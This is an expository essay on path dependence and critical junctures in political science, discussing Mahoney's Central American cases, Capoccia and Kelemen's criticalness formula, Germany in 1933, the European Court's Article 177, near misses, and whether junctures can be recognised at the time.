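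Costa Rica had been a poor and remote colony, so its liberals met few conservative opponents and had less need of an army to stay in power. Braulio Carrillo encouraged small farms, and in the 1840s only 11 of 89 coffee farms in the central valley covered more than about 35 hectares. The richest families made their money from lending, processing and exporting coffee rather than from owning most of the land. With no peasant revolt to fear, they were free to fight one another, and they used the army to do so until General Tomás Guardia seized power and made it independent of them. The army had never been needed to control farm labour, and now the families could no longer use it against one another. From the mid-1880s its share of the budget fell for most of the next fifty years. This decline looks self-reinforcing, because a smaller army was less able to resist the next cut.

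The move to democracy was more reactive. Without the army, the families turned to elections, often fraudulent ones, to settle who would govern. Losing factions sought votes from lower social classes, and in the early 1940s President Rafael Ángel Calderón allied with the communists. A disputed election in 1948 set off a short civil war, after which most factions accepted fully competitive elections as the alternative to more fighting. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1949.

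The scores cannot explain why Honduras and Nicaragua, which match Costa Rica and Guatemala almost exactly, had different outcomes. Mahoney attributes the difference to the United States. American companies took over Honduran banana growing, which supplied nearly 90 per cent of exports by 1930, and Washington forced José Santos Zelaya out of office in Nicaragua in 1909. Foreign companies also grew bananas in Guatemala and Costa Rica, but they arrived after the main reforms, when local owners already controlled the coffee economy. Intervention therefore diverted the countries that were still in the middle of reform, as expected if reform became harder to reverse with each step. However, the pressure was unequal, since Washington did nothing to Barrios or Guardia comparable to what it did to Zelaya.

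### Is a reactive chain only causal history?

Under Pierson's narrow definition, the massacre of 1932 and the Costa Rican settlement of 1948 are not path-dependent. Like nearly everything else, they have causes in the past, but neither made it harder to change course. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* criticizes the term for already covering anything from the vague notion that history matters to a lock-in that makes change impossible. Including reactive sequences broadens the term further.

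Mahoney's definition rules out most chains of causes, because a reactive sequence must start from a contingent event and its links must be nearly deterministic. The second condition is severe. Goldstone's chain has about six links from the exhausted surface seams to the railways. If each link had a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have had only a 53 per cent chance of occurring. At 99 per cent per link, it would have had a 94 per cent chance. A self-reinforcing sequence becomes harder to disrupt as it proceeds, whereas a reactive chain can break as easily at the last link as at the first.

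Few historical chains pass this test. English mine owners already drained their pits with horses, water wheels and tunnels, so steam was only one way to meet the demand for pumping that flooding created. Mahoney describes his own explanation of Central America as partial and probabilistic. The objection therefore holds for most reactive chains, at least as a criticism of the name.

A reactive chain can explain how Costa Rican democracy began. A theory that dealt only with persistence would miss this, because democracy was not an option that Carrillo chose and his successors preserved. But the chain ends in 1949, so it does not explain why democracy has lasted since then. Explaining that requires one of the four mechanisms, supported by separate evidence.

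### How far back to begin

Any starting event has earlier causes, so the choice of a starting point looks arbitrary. Goldstone's chain could start with the flooded pits, the shortage of wood or the geology that put coal near the English coast.

Mahoney's rule is to stop tracing a sequence back at the first event that earlier conditions do not explain. In a reactive sequence, this event is often the meeting of two developments with separate causes. Newcomen's engine, for example, used atmospheric pressure, which experimenters such as Otto von Guericke in Magdeburg had studied for reasons unconnected with coal. English geology did not ensure that this knowledge would exist by the time the pits flooded. Capoccia and Kelemen use a weaker standard, in which a choice can have causes and still be contingent if the people making it had other options within the limits those causes set. Both rules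 need a test for contingency.

Mahoney also answers empirically, by testing rival starting points on all five countries. An index of Spanish colonial influence separates Guatemala from Costa Rica but shows only small differences between neighbours, so it cannot explain why El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua diverged. The Depression fails as a starting point because the dictatorships of the 1930s closely resembled the regimes before them. Deborah Yashar had placed the turning point in the reform struggles of the 1940s and 1950s, and Mahoney finds this largely convincing for Guatemala and Costa Rica, the two countries she studied. But El Salvador came under military rule even though its reformers in the 1940s were as moderate as Costa Rica's.

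The comparison makes a good case against starting later, but it is less convincing against starting earlier because of Costa Rica. Mahoney concedes that the first liberals there favoured small farms largely because they had neither a class of big planters nor enough labourers for plantations. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons, whose work Capoccia discusses, call such differences critical antecedents, meaning differences that exist before the juncture and combine with people's choices to produce the outcome. Mahoney answers that the government continued to favour small farms even after it became clear that the best coffee land lay in the most populated districts, where labour was available.

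Like Costa Rica, Honduras had weak conservatives, and its liberals also favored small farms and used little force. Weak opposition may therefore explain the policy in both countries. If so, Carrillo and Soto had less discretion than the idea of a critical juncture requires. But Honduras did not become a democracy, so weak opposition alone cannot explain why Costa Rica did.

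## How to tell whether a period was a critical juncture

Whether the liberal reforms in Costa Rica and Honduras were critical junctures depends partly on the definition, because the leading definitions differ in how much choice a juncture requires. Collier and Collier require significant change that leaves a legacy, Mahoney requires a choice between available alternatives, and Capoccia and Kelemen require a short period in which people's choices matter much more than usual.

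If Carrillo favoured small farms in Costa Rica only because the country had too few labourers for plantations, his reforms would still be a critical juncture for Collier and Collier, because land ownership changed and the change lasted. Neither Mahoney nor Capoccia and Kelemen would count them, because Carrillo had no real alternative. The definitions also differ on reforms that a government seriously considers and narrowly rejects. Capoccia and Kelemen count such a "near miss" as a juncture. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, define a juncture as a major episode of institutional innovation, so a rejected reform does not qualify.

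All these scholars expect a critical juncture to have lasting consequences. Collier and Munck's rule is "no legacy, no critical juncture," and they borrow Robert Kaufman's phrase "great transformations" for sweeping changes that do not last. They think even a stable pattern of instability, such as Argentina's long deadlock over Peronism, can count as a legacy.

The rule is harder to apply where governments seldom enforce their own laws. Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, whose work Capoccia summarises, argue that people there have little reason to learn the rules or build careers around them, so the rules stay easy to replace. A researcher may learn little about such a country's politics from the founding of its constitution twenty years earlier. Levitsky and Murillo add that an early failure, perhaps through bad luck, can lead people to expect more failures. In that case the legacy would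 be the expectation rather than any particular rule.

### Which institution, and for how long

Capoccia and Kelemen's definition requires specifying which institution the period was critical for. The German revolution of November 1918 replaced an empire with a republic, but most judges and senior officials kept their posts, so it was much less of a turning point for the courts than for the regime. A single institution can also reach a turning point when politics is otherwise stable. New Zealand was a settled democracy in 1993 when its voters replaced their British-style electoral system with a proportional one, and under the new system no party won a majority of seats until 2020.

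Collier and Munck also warn against confusing a shock with the juncture that may follow it. Sidney Tarrow, for example, treats the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a shock and the changes in American law that followed as the juncture. Some shocks have little effect on a given institution. Collier and Collier found that even the Depression of the 1930s did not directly contribute to the labour politics they studied.

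The rule that a juncture must be short relative to its legacy makes its dates important. For Capoccia and Kelemen, a decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one that occurs the following year. Specialists on Argentina have asked whether the state began to incorporate labour in the 1930s rather than in 1943, when Perón's rise began. Collier and Collier weighed the evidence and kept the later date. The earlier date would have made the juncture much longer and placed a large part of it before the rise of Perón, whose choices were supposed to explain it.

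Finally, a critical juncture differs from a tipping point, where causes accumulate slowly until they pass a threshold and the outcome then changes fast. The probability of that outcome has been rising all along, and there is no brief period in which people's decisions matter far more than usual, though someone acting just before the threshold might still have delayed the change. On one reading of Britain's Reform Act, pressure mounted continuously, which would make 1832 a tipping point, whereas on Ertman's reading the decisions of 1827 to 1835 are better candidates for a critical juncture.

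To find out whether leaders could have chosen differently, Capoccia and Kelemen recommend reconstructing the decisions step by step, including the options that leaders considered and rejected. Minutes and letters often record a rejected plan as fully as the one adopted. The researcher then asks what would probably have followed from the rejected plan. To limit speculation, the researcher should change as little of the record as possible, choose an option that leaders only narrowly rejected, and stop before other things would have changed too.

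Comparing countries helps identify a critical juncture, because leaders in one country may have done what leaders in another only considered. However, cases from different dates may not be independent. Politicians who faced a strong fascist party in 1936 knew what had happened in Germany three years earlier, and some of them acted on that knowledge.

### Measuring how critical a juncture was

Sometimes scholars agree that two periods both mattered and disagree about which mattered more, as Mahoney and Yashar do about Central America. For such disputes Capoccia and Kelemen propose a score that they call criticalness:

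(P1 − P0) / (1 − ln P1) × ln(T1 / T0)

P0 is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P1 is its probability afterwards. T0 is the length of the juncture, T1 is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The first part of the formula measures what Capoccia and Kelemen call the probability jump. The divisor, 1 − ln P1, equals 1 when the outcome has become certain and grows as P1 falls, to about 1.7 at a probability of 0.5 and 3.3 at 0.1, so a juncture scores lower if it leaves the outcome possible but not certain. The second part, which they call temporal leverage, compares the length of the legacy with the length of the juncture. They take the logarithm because otherwise events in the distant past would get the highest scores even if they had barely changed the probability of the outcome.

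Suppose that a month of decisions raises the probability of an outcome from 0.2 to 0.9, and that the legacy lasts twelve years. Dividing the jump of 0.7 by 1.105 gives 0.633. The legacy is 144 times as long as the juncture, and the natural logarithm of 144 is 4.97, so the score is 0.633 times 4.97, or about 3.15. A legacy of twenty-four years would raise it only to 3.59. If the juncture had instead lasted ten years and the outcome had come one year later, the logarithm would be −2.30 and the score −1.46. Capoccia and Kelemen take a negative score to mean that the period was not a critical juncture for that outcome.

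They do not want historians to calculate these scores, since nobody can assign precise probabilities to past events. The formula is meant to make explicit what people already argue about when they defend rival accounts. For example, they say it captures why decisions that raised an outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.6 years beforehand may be more critical than decisions that raised it from 0.9 to 0.95 hours beforehand. The outcome was already likely before the later decisions. The first part of the formula, which leaves out time, comes to 0.33 for the early decisions and 0.05 for the late ones.

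The formula omits choice, which is central to Capoccia and Kelemen's definition. A drought that raised the probability of a revolution from 0.2 to 0.9 in one month would score as highly as a cabinet decision that did the same. A researcher therefore has to show separately that people could have acted differently, and the score can at most rank the periods that pass this test.

### Germany in January 1933

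Capoccia and Kelemen's model case comes from the historian Henry Turner, whose *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) covers German politics in the month before Hitler became chancellor. When the month began, the chancellor was Kurt von Schleicher, a general who had no majority in parliament. Franz von Papen, whom Schleicher had helped push out as chancellor, negotiated with Hitler behind his back. President Paul von Hindenburg refused Schleicher's request to dissolve parliament and postpone new elections, and Schleicher resigned on 28 January. Two days later Hindenburg appointed Hitler to lead a cabinet in which conservatives far outnumbered Nazis. Papen believed the conservatives could control Hitler.

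Turner thinks that Germany could no longer have returned to full democracy that month, but that a military regime was still possible. He counts barely a dozen people whose decisions mattered. He considers the objection that powerful interests behind the scenes were steering them, in which case the real causes would lie in German society and what happened that month would have mattered little. He concludes from documents largely unavailable to earlier historians that these men were free to follow their own preferences.

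The second part of the argument is that a different decision would have led to a different outcome. Turner's evidence is that the army could keep order, that many soldiers were hostile to Hitler, and that the Nazi vote was falling (from 37 to 33 per cent between the two elections of 1932). The claim that the army could keep order is the least secure. In December 1932 the officer Eugen Ott told the cabinet, after a staff exercise, that the army might not cope if Nazis and Communists rose together. But Schleicher was using the exercise to bring down Papen's government, so Ott may well have made the army look weaker than it was.

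If Turner is right, the case fits the definition closely. One month of decisions preceded a regime that lasted twelve years, and Capoccia and Kelemen judge that a fully consolidated Nazi regime was far more probable at the end of that month than at the start. The made-up figures that gave 3.15 are for a juncture of this kind.

The result depends heavily on the outcome a researcher chooses. If the outcome is the end of parliamentary democracy rather than the start of Nazi rule, January 1933 hardly matters, because by Turner's account democracy was already lost. If the probability of that outcome rose from 0.95 to 0.99 over the month, the score would be only about 0.2. A researcher studying the end of democracy would have to look earlier, perhaps to 1930, when Hindenburg's chancellors began to govern by emergency decree.

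Capoccia and Kelemen also measure time inconsistently. In the formula, T1 runs from the end of the juncture to the outcome, but for Germany they use the twelve years that the Nazi regime lasted. If the outcome is a consolidated regime, it arrived within about six months, since the government banned all other parties in July 1933. Setting T1 to six months lowers the score from 3.15 to 1.13. The length of the legacy seems closer to what they mean, because otherwise a dictatorship that took hold quickly would score lower than one that took years to do so.

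### Article 177 and the European Court

In the German case, a regime fell in a month. Capoccia and Kelemen chose their other case, the growth of European law, because most scholars regard it as gradual. Over fifty years the European Union's treaties came to work much like a constitution, and Capoccia and Kelemen ask which of two moments contributed more to this change.

Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958, lets a national court that is hearing a case on European law ask the European Court of Justice what that law means. Final courts of appeal must ask. According to Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik and Anne-Marie Slaughter, a junior German customs official suggested the article during the negotiations, and the governments did not foresee its effects.

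The other moment came in 1963 and 1964, when the Court announced two doctrines. Direct effect lets people rely on European law in their own country's courts, and supremacy means that European law overrides conflicting national laws. The European legal system could not have developed as it did without these doctrines, so the rulings look like the obvious turning point.

Capoccia and Kelemen nevertheless choose Article 177 as the critical juncture. It started a process that each participant had a reason to continue. References from national courts gave the European Court many cases, and so a body of past judgments to cite in bolder rulings. National judges gained an ally in their disputes at home, and private litigants gained a way to challenge domestic policy. Both famous rulings began as questions that national courts referred under Article 177.

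The rulings do less well on two of the criteria. They did not settle the matter at once, because governments and national courts were slow to accept the doctrines. Capoccia and Kelemen think the process took until 1979, and sixteen years is a long time for a juncture. Even that date may be early, since France's highest administrative court held out until 1989. The Court also had a lasting interest in extending European law and a steady supply of cases, so it might well have announced the doctrines later if it had not done so in 1963 and 1964. Its choices in those years were therefore not much more likely to matter than its choices in other years.

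A period's dates can greatly affect its score under the formula. The formal treaty negotiations took about nine months and ended fifty years before Capoccia and Kelemen published their article in 2007, so temporal leverage is ln(600/9), or 4.2. For a juncture from 1963 to 1979, followed by twenty-eight more years, it is ln(28/16), or about 0.56. Even if both periods had raised the probability of the outcome equally, the negotiations would score more than seven times as high.

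But the negotiators of 1957 might have adopted a procedure like Article 177 even without the customs official, because the coal and steel treaty of 1951 already let national courts refer some questions to the Court. The Court's decision in 1963 may also have been more open than Capoccia and Kelemen allow. Its own advocate general advised against direct effect, and the three governments that submitted arguments all opposed it. A ruling against direct effect might have delayed the doctrine only until the next suitable case, or later judges might have felt bound to follow it. Capoccia and Kelemen acknowledge that they have not fully explored how far Article 177 raised the probability of the outcome. Their comparison does show that an event can be necessary for an outcome without being a critical juncture, because something else would probably have had the same effect in its absence.

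### How open was the choice?

Some of the disagreement about junctures comes from the word "contingency", which scholars use in eight distinct ways, some of them contradictory, according to *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*. Capoccia uses a weaker sense than Mahoney's, taken from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who wrote of studying what happened "in the context of what could have happened". By that standard, Hindenburg's choice to appoint Hitler was contingent if he could realistically have backed Schleicher, even though he had reasons for choosing Hitler.

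Dan Slater and Erica Simmons (2010) think scholars have overemphasised contingency. They argue that critical antecedents, the differences between countries that predate the juncture, affect which options leaders face. Collier and Munck find support for this in the Latin American labour study. Before the state incorporated labour, rural landowners firmly controlled their workers in some countries and were losing control in others, where peasants had begun to organise. These differences substantially matched the later types of incorporation, though Collier and Munck do not claim that they determined them. Cárdenas could hardly have built a party on peasant leagues in a country where landowners still controlled the villages.

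Slater and Simmons also study earlier conditions because they fear that a detailed account of who persuaded whom in one crisis cannot be turned into a theory that applies elsewhere. Capoccia agrees that researchers should not assume that countries were alike before a juncture. But he argues that favourable conditions often fail to explain the result, because the people who want change may not be mobilised, as in Britain for decades before 1832, or their attempt may narrowly fail.

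The outcome may also be one that nobody wanted. Stathis Kalyvas studied how Catholic parties arose in western Europe in the late nineteenth century, when liberal governments were attacking the influence of the Church. Neither the Church nor conservative politicians wanted Catholic parties, since both thought such parties would do them more harm than good. Their separate responses to the liberals produced these parties anyway. Unwanted results can still be predictable, as traffic jams are, so this alone does not refute Slater and Simmons. France is stronger evidence, because Kalyvas found the conditions for a Catholic party there but no such party.

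Mark Blyth, whom Capoccia also discusses, argues more radically that people in an economic crisis have to decide what kind of crisis it is before they can decide what to do, and that powerful groups compete to influence that judgment. In the 1970s, business organisations in the United States and Sweden persuaded others, including groups whose interests had seemed opposed to theirs, that inflation was the main problem. If people change their view of their own interests during a juncture, the interests they had beforehand cannot determine how it ends.

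*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer 2009, published in revised form in 2012) takes another approach, dividing the causes of a juncture into two kinds. Permissive conditions loosen the usual constraints on what people can do, and productive conditions make countries diverge while those constraints are loose. In Germany, the permissive conditions would include the Depression and the collapse of any majority in parliament, which let a few men around the president decide who governed. The productive condition would be the bargain between Papen and Hitler. Without the permissive conditions, Papen would have been a former chancellor with little influence over who governed.

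This division shows why a shock alone explains little. The Depression weakened governments across the industrial world, but most of them did not become dictatorships. When constraints loosen but no productive condition follows, Soifer calls this a crisis without change, while Capoccia and Kelemen might call it a near miss. Soifer does not settle the argument about choice. A productive condition can be a decision or a feature of society, and Capoccia notes that Soifer calls himself "agnostic" about which matters more.

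Capoccia also objects to treating divergence between countries as part of the definition of a critical juncture, as Soifer, Slater and Simmons all do. He argues that countries may diverge as a result of a juncture, and that scholars should define a concept independently of its results. The objection is fair, but it also applies to definitions that require a legacy. Even Capoccia and Kelemen's definition refers to a later outcome, though only in terms of how likely people's choices were to affect it.

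More recent work keeps several of these distinctions. In a 2022 volume edited by Collier and Munck, David Collier presents the framework as a five-step template. It includes an aftermath between the juncture and the legacy, during which the legacy takes shape. The template still defines the juncture as an episode of institutional change, so the disagreement over near misses remains. Munck (2021), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Critical Juncture Research*, written for the same volume, argues that some of the framework's core ideas need to change to strengthen its foundations.

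Other scholars have turned from periods to single events. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* separates an event's power to bring about an outcome from its role in making the outcome possible, much as Soifer separates productive from permissive conditions. Luis Schenoni combines periods and events. In his account, a long period such as a war, which is shaped largely by earlier conditions, contains short events such as battles, whose results are more open. On this view, Germany's juncture could run from 1930 to 1933. The collapse of parliamentary government would owe much to the Depression, while the choice of Hitler would depend on a few men in one month.

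Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, advises scholars to avoid an "inevitability framework". In Collier and Munck's summary, he wants them to assume neither that the choice was open nor that earlier conditions had settled it, and to find out in each case by tracing how the decisions came about. Definitions that include contingency make this harder, because a scholar who has already called a period a critical juncture has an incentive to find that its leaders were free to choose. Turner avoided this problem when studying Germany by treating the leaders' freedom as a claim the documents might disprove.

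Dunning, drawing on the sociologist Stanley Lieberson, applies the same caution to legacies, because small risks add up over the years as they do along a reactive chain. An institution with a 98 per cent chance of lasting through any given year has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. For a 90 per cent chance, its annual risk of collapse must be only about 0.2 per cent. Few new institutions are that secure. Where increasing returns operate, the risk should fall as the institution ages, so a researcher who claims a fifty-year legacy needs evidence of what protected the institution in its first years, when it was easiest to abolish.

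## Near misses and recognising a juncture at the time

Researchers usually find a critical juncture by tracing an existing institution back to its origin. Pierson recommended this method, and it works well for explaining a single institution, but it leads only to periods that produced something new. When a parliament nearly replaces a constitution but keeps the old one, there is no new constitution to trace back. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that comparisons built this way suffer from selection bias, in which the choice of cases distorts the findings.

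Suppose that twelve countries come close to replacing their constitutions and six do. A researcher suspects that an economic slump explains why those six did.

| Outcome | Countries | Had a severe slump | Had a divided army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced the constitution | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Came close, kept the old one | 6 | 6 | 1 |

All twelve countries had slumps, so the slump cannot explain why six replaced their constitutions and six did not. The army is a better candidate. Five of the six countries with a divided army replaced their constitution, compared with one of the six with a united army. Someone who studied only the six replacements would probably call the slump the cause, because it came before all six, while the army was divided in only five.

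The slump may still matter by loosening constraints enough for a country to come close at all, as the Depression did in Weimar Germany. To find out, the researcher would need to add countries that never came close. Even Collier and Munck, who do not count near misses as junctures, would need the bottom row for the comparison.

Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman (2024), in *Experiments About Institutions*, complain that scholars have concentrated on upheavals that succeeded, such as the French Revolution and the fall of the Berlin Wall. They want more work on cases like Beijing in 1989 and Egypt, where protesters drove out Hosni Mubarak in 2011 and the army was soon back in control. Their oldest example is 1848, which the historian G. M. Trevelyan called "the turning point at which modern history failed to turn". The king of Prussia kept his throne, so the year was a near miss for the monarchy, but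 the same upheaval produced Prussia's three-class franchise, which made it a juncture for voting law with a long legacy.

### Democracies that survived

Capoccia's book *Defending Democracy* (2005) compares interwar democracies that collapsed, Italy and Germany, with three that survived strong extremist movements, Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Finland.

Italy and Finland contrast sharply. In October 1922 the Italian cabinet prepared a decree of martial law to stop the Fascists marching on Rome. King Victor Emmanuel III refused to sign it and invited Mussolini to form a government. In Finland, the far-right Lapua movement had already kidnapped several opponents, including a former president, when its armed supporters gathered at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki, in early 1932 and demanded that the government resign. The conservative president, Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, owed his election partly to the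 movement, but he told the men over the radio to go home, and they gave up within days. The government then banned the movement under a law that parliament had passed against the communists.

In Belgium the decision lay with party leaders. Léon Degrelle's Rexist party won 21 of the 202 seats in the lower house in 1936, mostly with votes from former supporters of the Catholic party. The next year Degrelle forced a by-election in Brussels and stood in it. The Catholics could have treated him as a possible ally, but they joined the Socialists and Liberals in backing a single candidate, Prime Minister Paul van Zeeland, who won about three-quarters of the vote. Capoccia focused particularly on parties in the Catholics' position, because the party closest to the extremists often has the most to gain by joining them.

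Capoccia and Kelemen think that including the democracies that survived strengthens the findings about key decisions, but how much depends on how similar the crises were. After the election of July 1932, Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats in the German parliament, so no majority was possible without one of them. In Belgium the Rexists, Flemish nationalists and Communists held under a quarter. Van Zeeland's allies could therefore still form a majority without them, and this difference from Germany predates anyone's decision in 1937. The difference in circumstances matters less for Finland, where so much depended on Svinhufvud's choice. He made it before Hitler took office, so he could not have learned from Germany's example, though he did have Italy's.

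American presidents provide a comparison within one country. The political scientist Stephen Skowronek argued that a few presidents, such as Franklin Roosevelt, took office as opponents of a failing political order and rebuilt it. Curt Nichols and Adam Myers (2010, summarised by Capoccia) tried to identify every president who had this opportunity. To rebuild the order, a president had to change the main issue dividing the parties and assemble a new majority coalition. Some who had the opportunity did not manage this. Looking only at the successes would wrongly suggest that a weak order and a president opposed to it are enough for rebuilding.

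Nichols and Myers also found that the order could still be rebuilt after a president failed, but much more slowly. A near miss may therefore only postpone a change. Researchers who stop at the end of the failed presidency could classify the same case differently from those who look twenty years further on.

### Which failures count

Constitutions rarely change, and most years without a change are useless as evidence. A study of military coups gains nothing by including Iceland, which has no army. James Mahoney and Gary Goertz formalised this idea in 2004 as the Possibility Principle, under which a negative case counts only if the outcome was possible there. They suggested including a case if at least one of the theory's causes was present, unless a known condition made the outcome impossible.

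Capoccia and Kelemen's standard for a near miss is stricter, since leaders must have seriously considered an available alternative and only narrowly rejected it. A country that had a deep slump but no serious talk of a new constitution would be a negative case for Mahoney and Goertz but not a near miss for Capoccia and Kelemen. Adding many such countries to the table would further weaken the slump as an explanation.

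The narrower standard is hard to apply because there is usually no measure of how narrowly an outcome was decided. Sometimes there is a vote count, as in 1995, when voters in Quebec rejected sovereignty by 50.6 per cent to 49.4, a margin of about 54,000 votes. More often, historians have to judge. Callen and colleagues note that in Beijing in 1989 some in the Communist Party considered a compromise with the protesters before the hardliners won the argument. One historian can read this as a close decision, while another can say that Deng Xiaoping had the last word and was never likely to give way. Once a regime has survived, its strength tends to look obvious, and a researcher attached to a theory can always dismiss a case that doesn't fit it as never really close.

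Minutes and letters from the time give some protection against hindsight, because people wrote them before they knew the result. It would also help if researchers settled on their list of near misses before checking which causes were present, though historians seldom work that way.

### What nobody can know yet

Historians have trouble deciding how open a past moment was, and people living through one also don't know what will follow it. In 1965 the philosopher Arthur Danto argued that some true descriptions of an event are unavailable when it happens. He imagined a chronicler who instantly knows and records everything as it occurs. Even this chronicler could not write in 1618 that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because the sentence depends on what happened in the following thirty years. The social scientist Duncan Watts gives the example of the storming of the Bastille in the Cosmos article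 *Historical significance is extremely difficult to predict*. It was one event among many in the summer of 1789, and its full significance became clear only months or years later.

Danto's argument applies fully to Collier and Munck's definition. If a juncture must have a legacy, then "this is a critical juncture", like the sentence about 1618, can be known to be true only later. The argument applies only partly to Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, because an observer can see at the time whether leaders have several options, but not whether the result will outlast the juncture that produced it.

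In *The World Changed Today!*, Tarrow (2017) examines a claim he made in real time. On the morning of 11 September 2001, he told David Collier by telephone that the world had changed that day. Sixteen years later he thought the attacks had set off a critical juncture, but not for any reason he had in mind during the call, when he was reacting to the horror of the falling towers. The changes he later found important were small and hard to see, such as the spread of secrecy from national security into ordinary law. Private companies with government contracts began to use the state secrets doctrine to defend themselves in disputes over contracts, patents and employment. Tarrow concludes that nobody could have predicted such changes, and that researchers can find them only by tracing what follows a shock.

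### Two million cables

Tarrow's claim is one anecdote, but Risi, Sharma and colleagues tested many judgments at once in *Predicting history* (2019). They treated a claim that an event is historic as a prediction about what future historians will think. Historians who disagree about which events mattered usually cite different documents, so whether historians later select a document can serve as a proxy for the event's importance.

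The researchers used nearly two million declassified cables that American diplomats sent between 1973 and 1979. They scored each cable by how important it had seemed at the time, using signs such as its urgency and level of secrecy. According to BloombergQuint's *We Are Living in Historic Times. Or Are We?*, human annotators helped to construct the scores. The researchers then compared the scores with *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a collection that professional historians compile decades after the events. The historians had selected roughly 2,000 of the cables, or about 0.1 per cent.

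Scientific American reports that the highest-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely to appear in the historians' collection than the lowest-scoring ones. That gap is large relative to the small share of cables selected overall. If the historians took almost none of the lowest-scoring cables, they took about one in 25 of the highest-scoring, some forty times the average rate. The diplomats' ratings therefore helped predict which cables historians would select, but on this estimate about 96% of the highest-scoring cables were still left out.

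Risi and his colleagues also trained machine-learning models on the archive. The models identified some of the documents that historians later chose, but flagged too many others and missed many that turned out to matter. Both kinds of error grew as the number of documents increased. The researchers concluded that historical significance is extremely hard to predict, although such models could help archivists narrow a very large collection.

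A cable covers something much smaller than a juncture, and a diplomat who marks one urgent wants a quick answer, which is different from predicting its historical importance. Few people in 1933 overlooked Hitler's appointment. The cables are therefore better evidence about small decisions, like the customs official's suggestion that became Article 177, than about open political crises. They also depend on what archivists kept. If everyone at the time thought a document trivial and threw it away, later historians cannot select it, and the figures omit the error.

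### Naming a crisis

Predictions about politics can change politics. Economists can measure a fall in output, but in Mark Blyth's account, as Capoccia describes it, whoever wins the argument over what kind of crisis this is also determines which new institutions look like a solution. Blyth thinks the state won this argument in the 1930s and business won it in the 1970s. John Hogan and David Doyle describe a similar sequence, in which an economic shock discredits old policies, then officials, academics or politicians promote new ideas, and radical change follows only when enough people agree on one of them.

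Ronald Krebs applied the idea to small wars. He found that what happens to executive powers afterwards depends partly on how leaders described the war. Promises to civilise another country usually led to disappointment and then to pressure for reform at home, while promises only to restore an earlier state of affairs generally did not.

Adaptive expectations can undermine an institution as well as sustain it, so a claim that an old order is finished can help to end it. If businesses and officials believe that a court or a currency will soon disappear, they stop investing in it, and it becomes easier to abolish.

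Some evidence comes from Afghanistan, where NATO surveyed about 11,500 people every quarter and asked whether the national army would be able to defeat the Taliban. Callen and colleagues found that people took more disputes to state courts in districts and periods where more people expected the Taliban to lose. The link was small. When confidence was ten percentage points higher, the use of state courts was about 0.4 points higher, from an average of 21 per cent. The link was weaker where neighbours disagreed about who would win, presumably because a court's judgment is worth less if the other party expects the court to disappear, but this result is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for each district's own trend. These findings don't show whether confidence or working courts came first.

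### The claims of 2008 and 2020

The 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic both prompted confident announcements that an era had ended. On 25 September 2008, ten days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the French president Nicolas Sarkozy declared in Toulon that laissez-faire was finished. On the same day Peer Steinbrück, the German finance minister, told parliament that the United States would lose its position as the superpower of world finance.

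Steinbrück's claim is the easier to check, and so far he has been wrong. In 2008 the dollar made up a little under two-thirds of the reserves whose currency central banks reported, and fifteen years later it still made up well over half. The crisis may have strengthened the dollar's position at first, because the Federal Reserve lent dollars to foreign central banks that could not get them elsewhere.

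Sarkozy was right about some rules. In 2010 regulators agreed to raise the highest-quality capital that banks must normally hold from 2 per cent of their risk-weighted assets to 7 per cent. In 2014 the European Central Bank took over supervision of the eurozone's largest banks, a power that national governments had long kept. But governments did not abandon open markets, and by June 2010 the leaders of the G20 countries were promising to halve their budget deficits by 2013. As Blyth would expect, many governments had changed their diagnosis and now saw a crisis that had begun in private banks as one of public spending.

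The 2008 financial crisis looks like a juncture for European bank supervision, but by Capoccia and Kelemen's standard it was hardly even a near miss for the market economy as a whole, since few people in power considered replacing that system.

In March 2020 President Emmanuel Macron told the French that things would not go back to how they had been before the pandemic. A few weeks later Henry Kissinger wrote that the pandemic would alter the world order forever, while Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted that it would speed up existing trends more than it changed their direction. Kissinger's claim is too vague to test. Where governments had put an end date on their emergency measures, they mostly let them expire, which fits Haass's prediction better than Macron's.

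One lapse was a near miss. In 2021 the United States paid most families a monthly allowance for each child, and child poverty fell sharply. The House of Representatives voted to extend the payments, but the Senate was evenly divided, and the bill failed when one Democrat, Joe Manchin, refused to support it.

The European Union's joint borrowing is the strongest candidate for a juncture. In 2020 its governments agreed to raise 750 billion euros jointly, after Germany had refused anything similar for years. Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister, invoked Alexander Hamilton, who had persuaded the American federal government to take over the states' debts in 1790. Other governments insisted that the borrowing would happen only once. In 2025 EU governments agreed to borrow together again, this time up to 150 billion euros for defence loans. This suggests that the 2020 agreement made joint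 debt easier to repeat, but five years is too short to know whether it will become a permanent institution.

People remember bold claims like these partly because they proved right or absurdly wrong, so these examples cannot show how often such announcements are true. It was at least possible to check the ones that named a particular institution.

### Signs in real time

The most direct sign of a juncture is that someone with the power to change an institution is seriously weighing more than one plan for it, and those who could normally block a change have lost the means or the will to do so. Finns could follow Svinhufvud's dilemma on the radio. But many such choices happen in private, as Papen's bargaining with Hitler mostly did.

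Callen and colleagues propose recognising a juncture by tracking what ordinary people expect. If several futures are open, beliefs about future institutions should be spread out. In September 2008, 39 per cent of Afghans in NATO's survey thought the army would defeat the Taliban, 23 per cent thought it would not, and 34 per cent were unsure. Confidence in an army victory rose by about eight points after the press reported a request for 60,000 more American troops, and fell by almost as much after news of a withdrawal.

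The measure is weak on timing. Callen and colleagues treat the whole period from 2001 to 2021 as a plausible juncture, which is much longer than Capoccia and Kelemen's definition comfortably allows. Widespread doubt showed that the conflict was unresolved, but not when it would end. Surveys also work badly where people hide their opinions. In a dictatorship, most citizens may privately want change while each believes the others do not.

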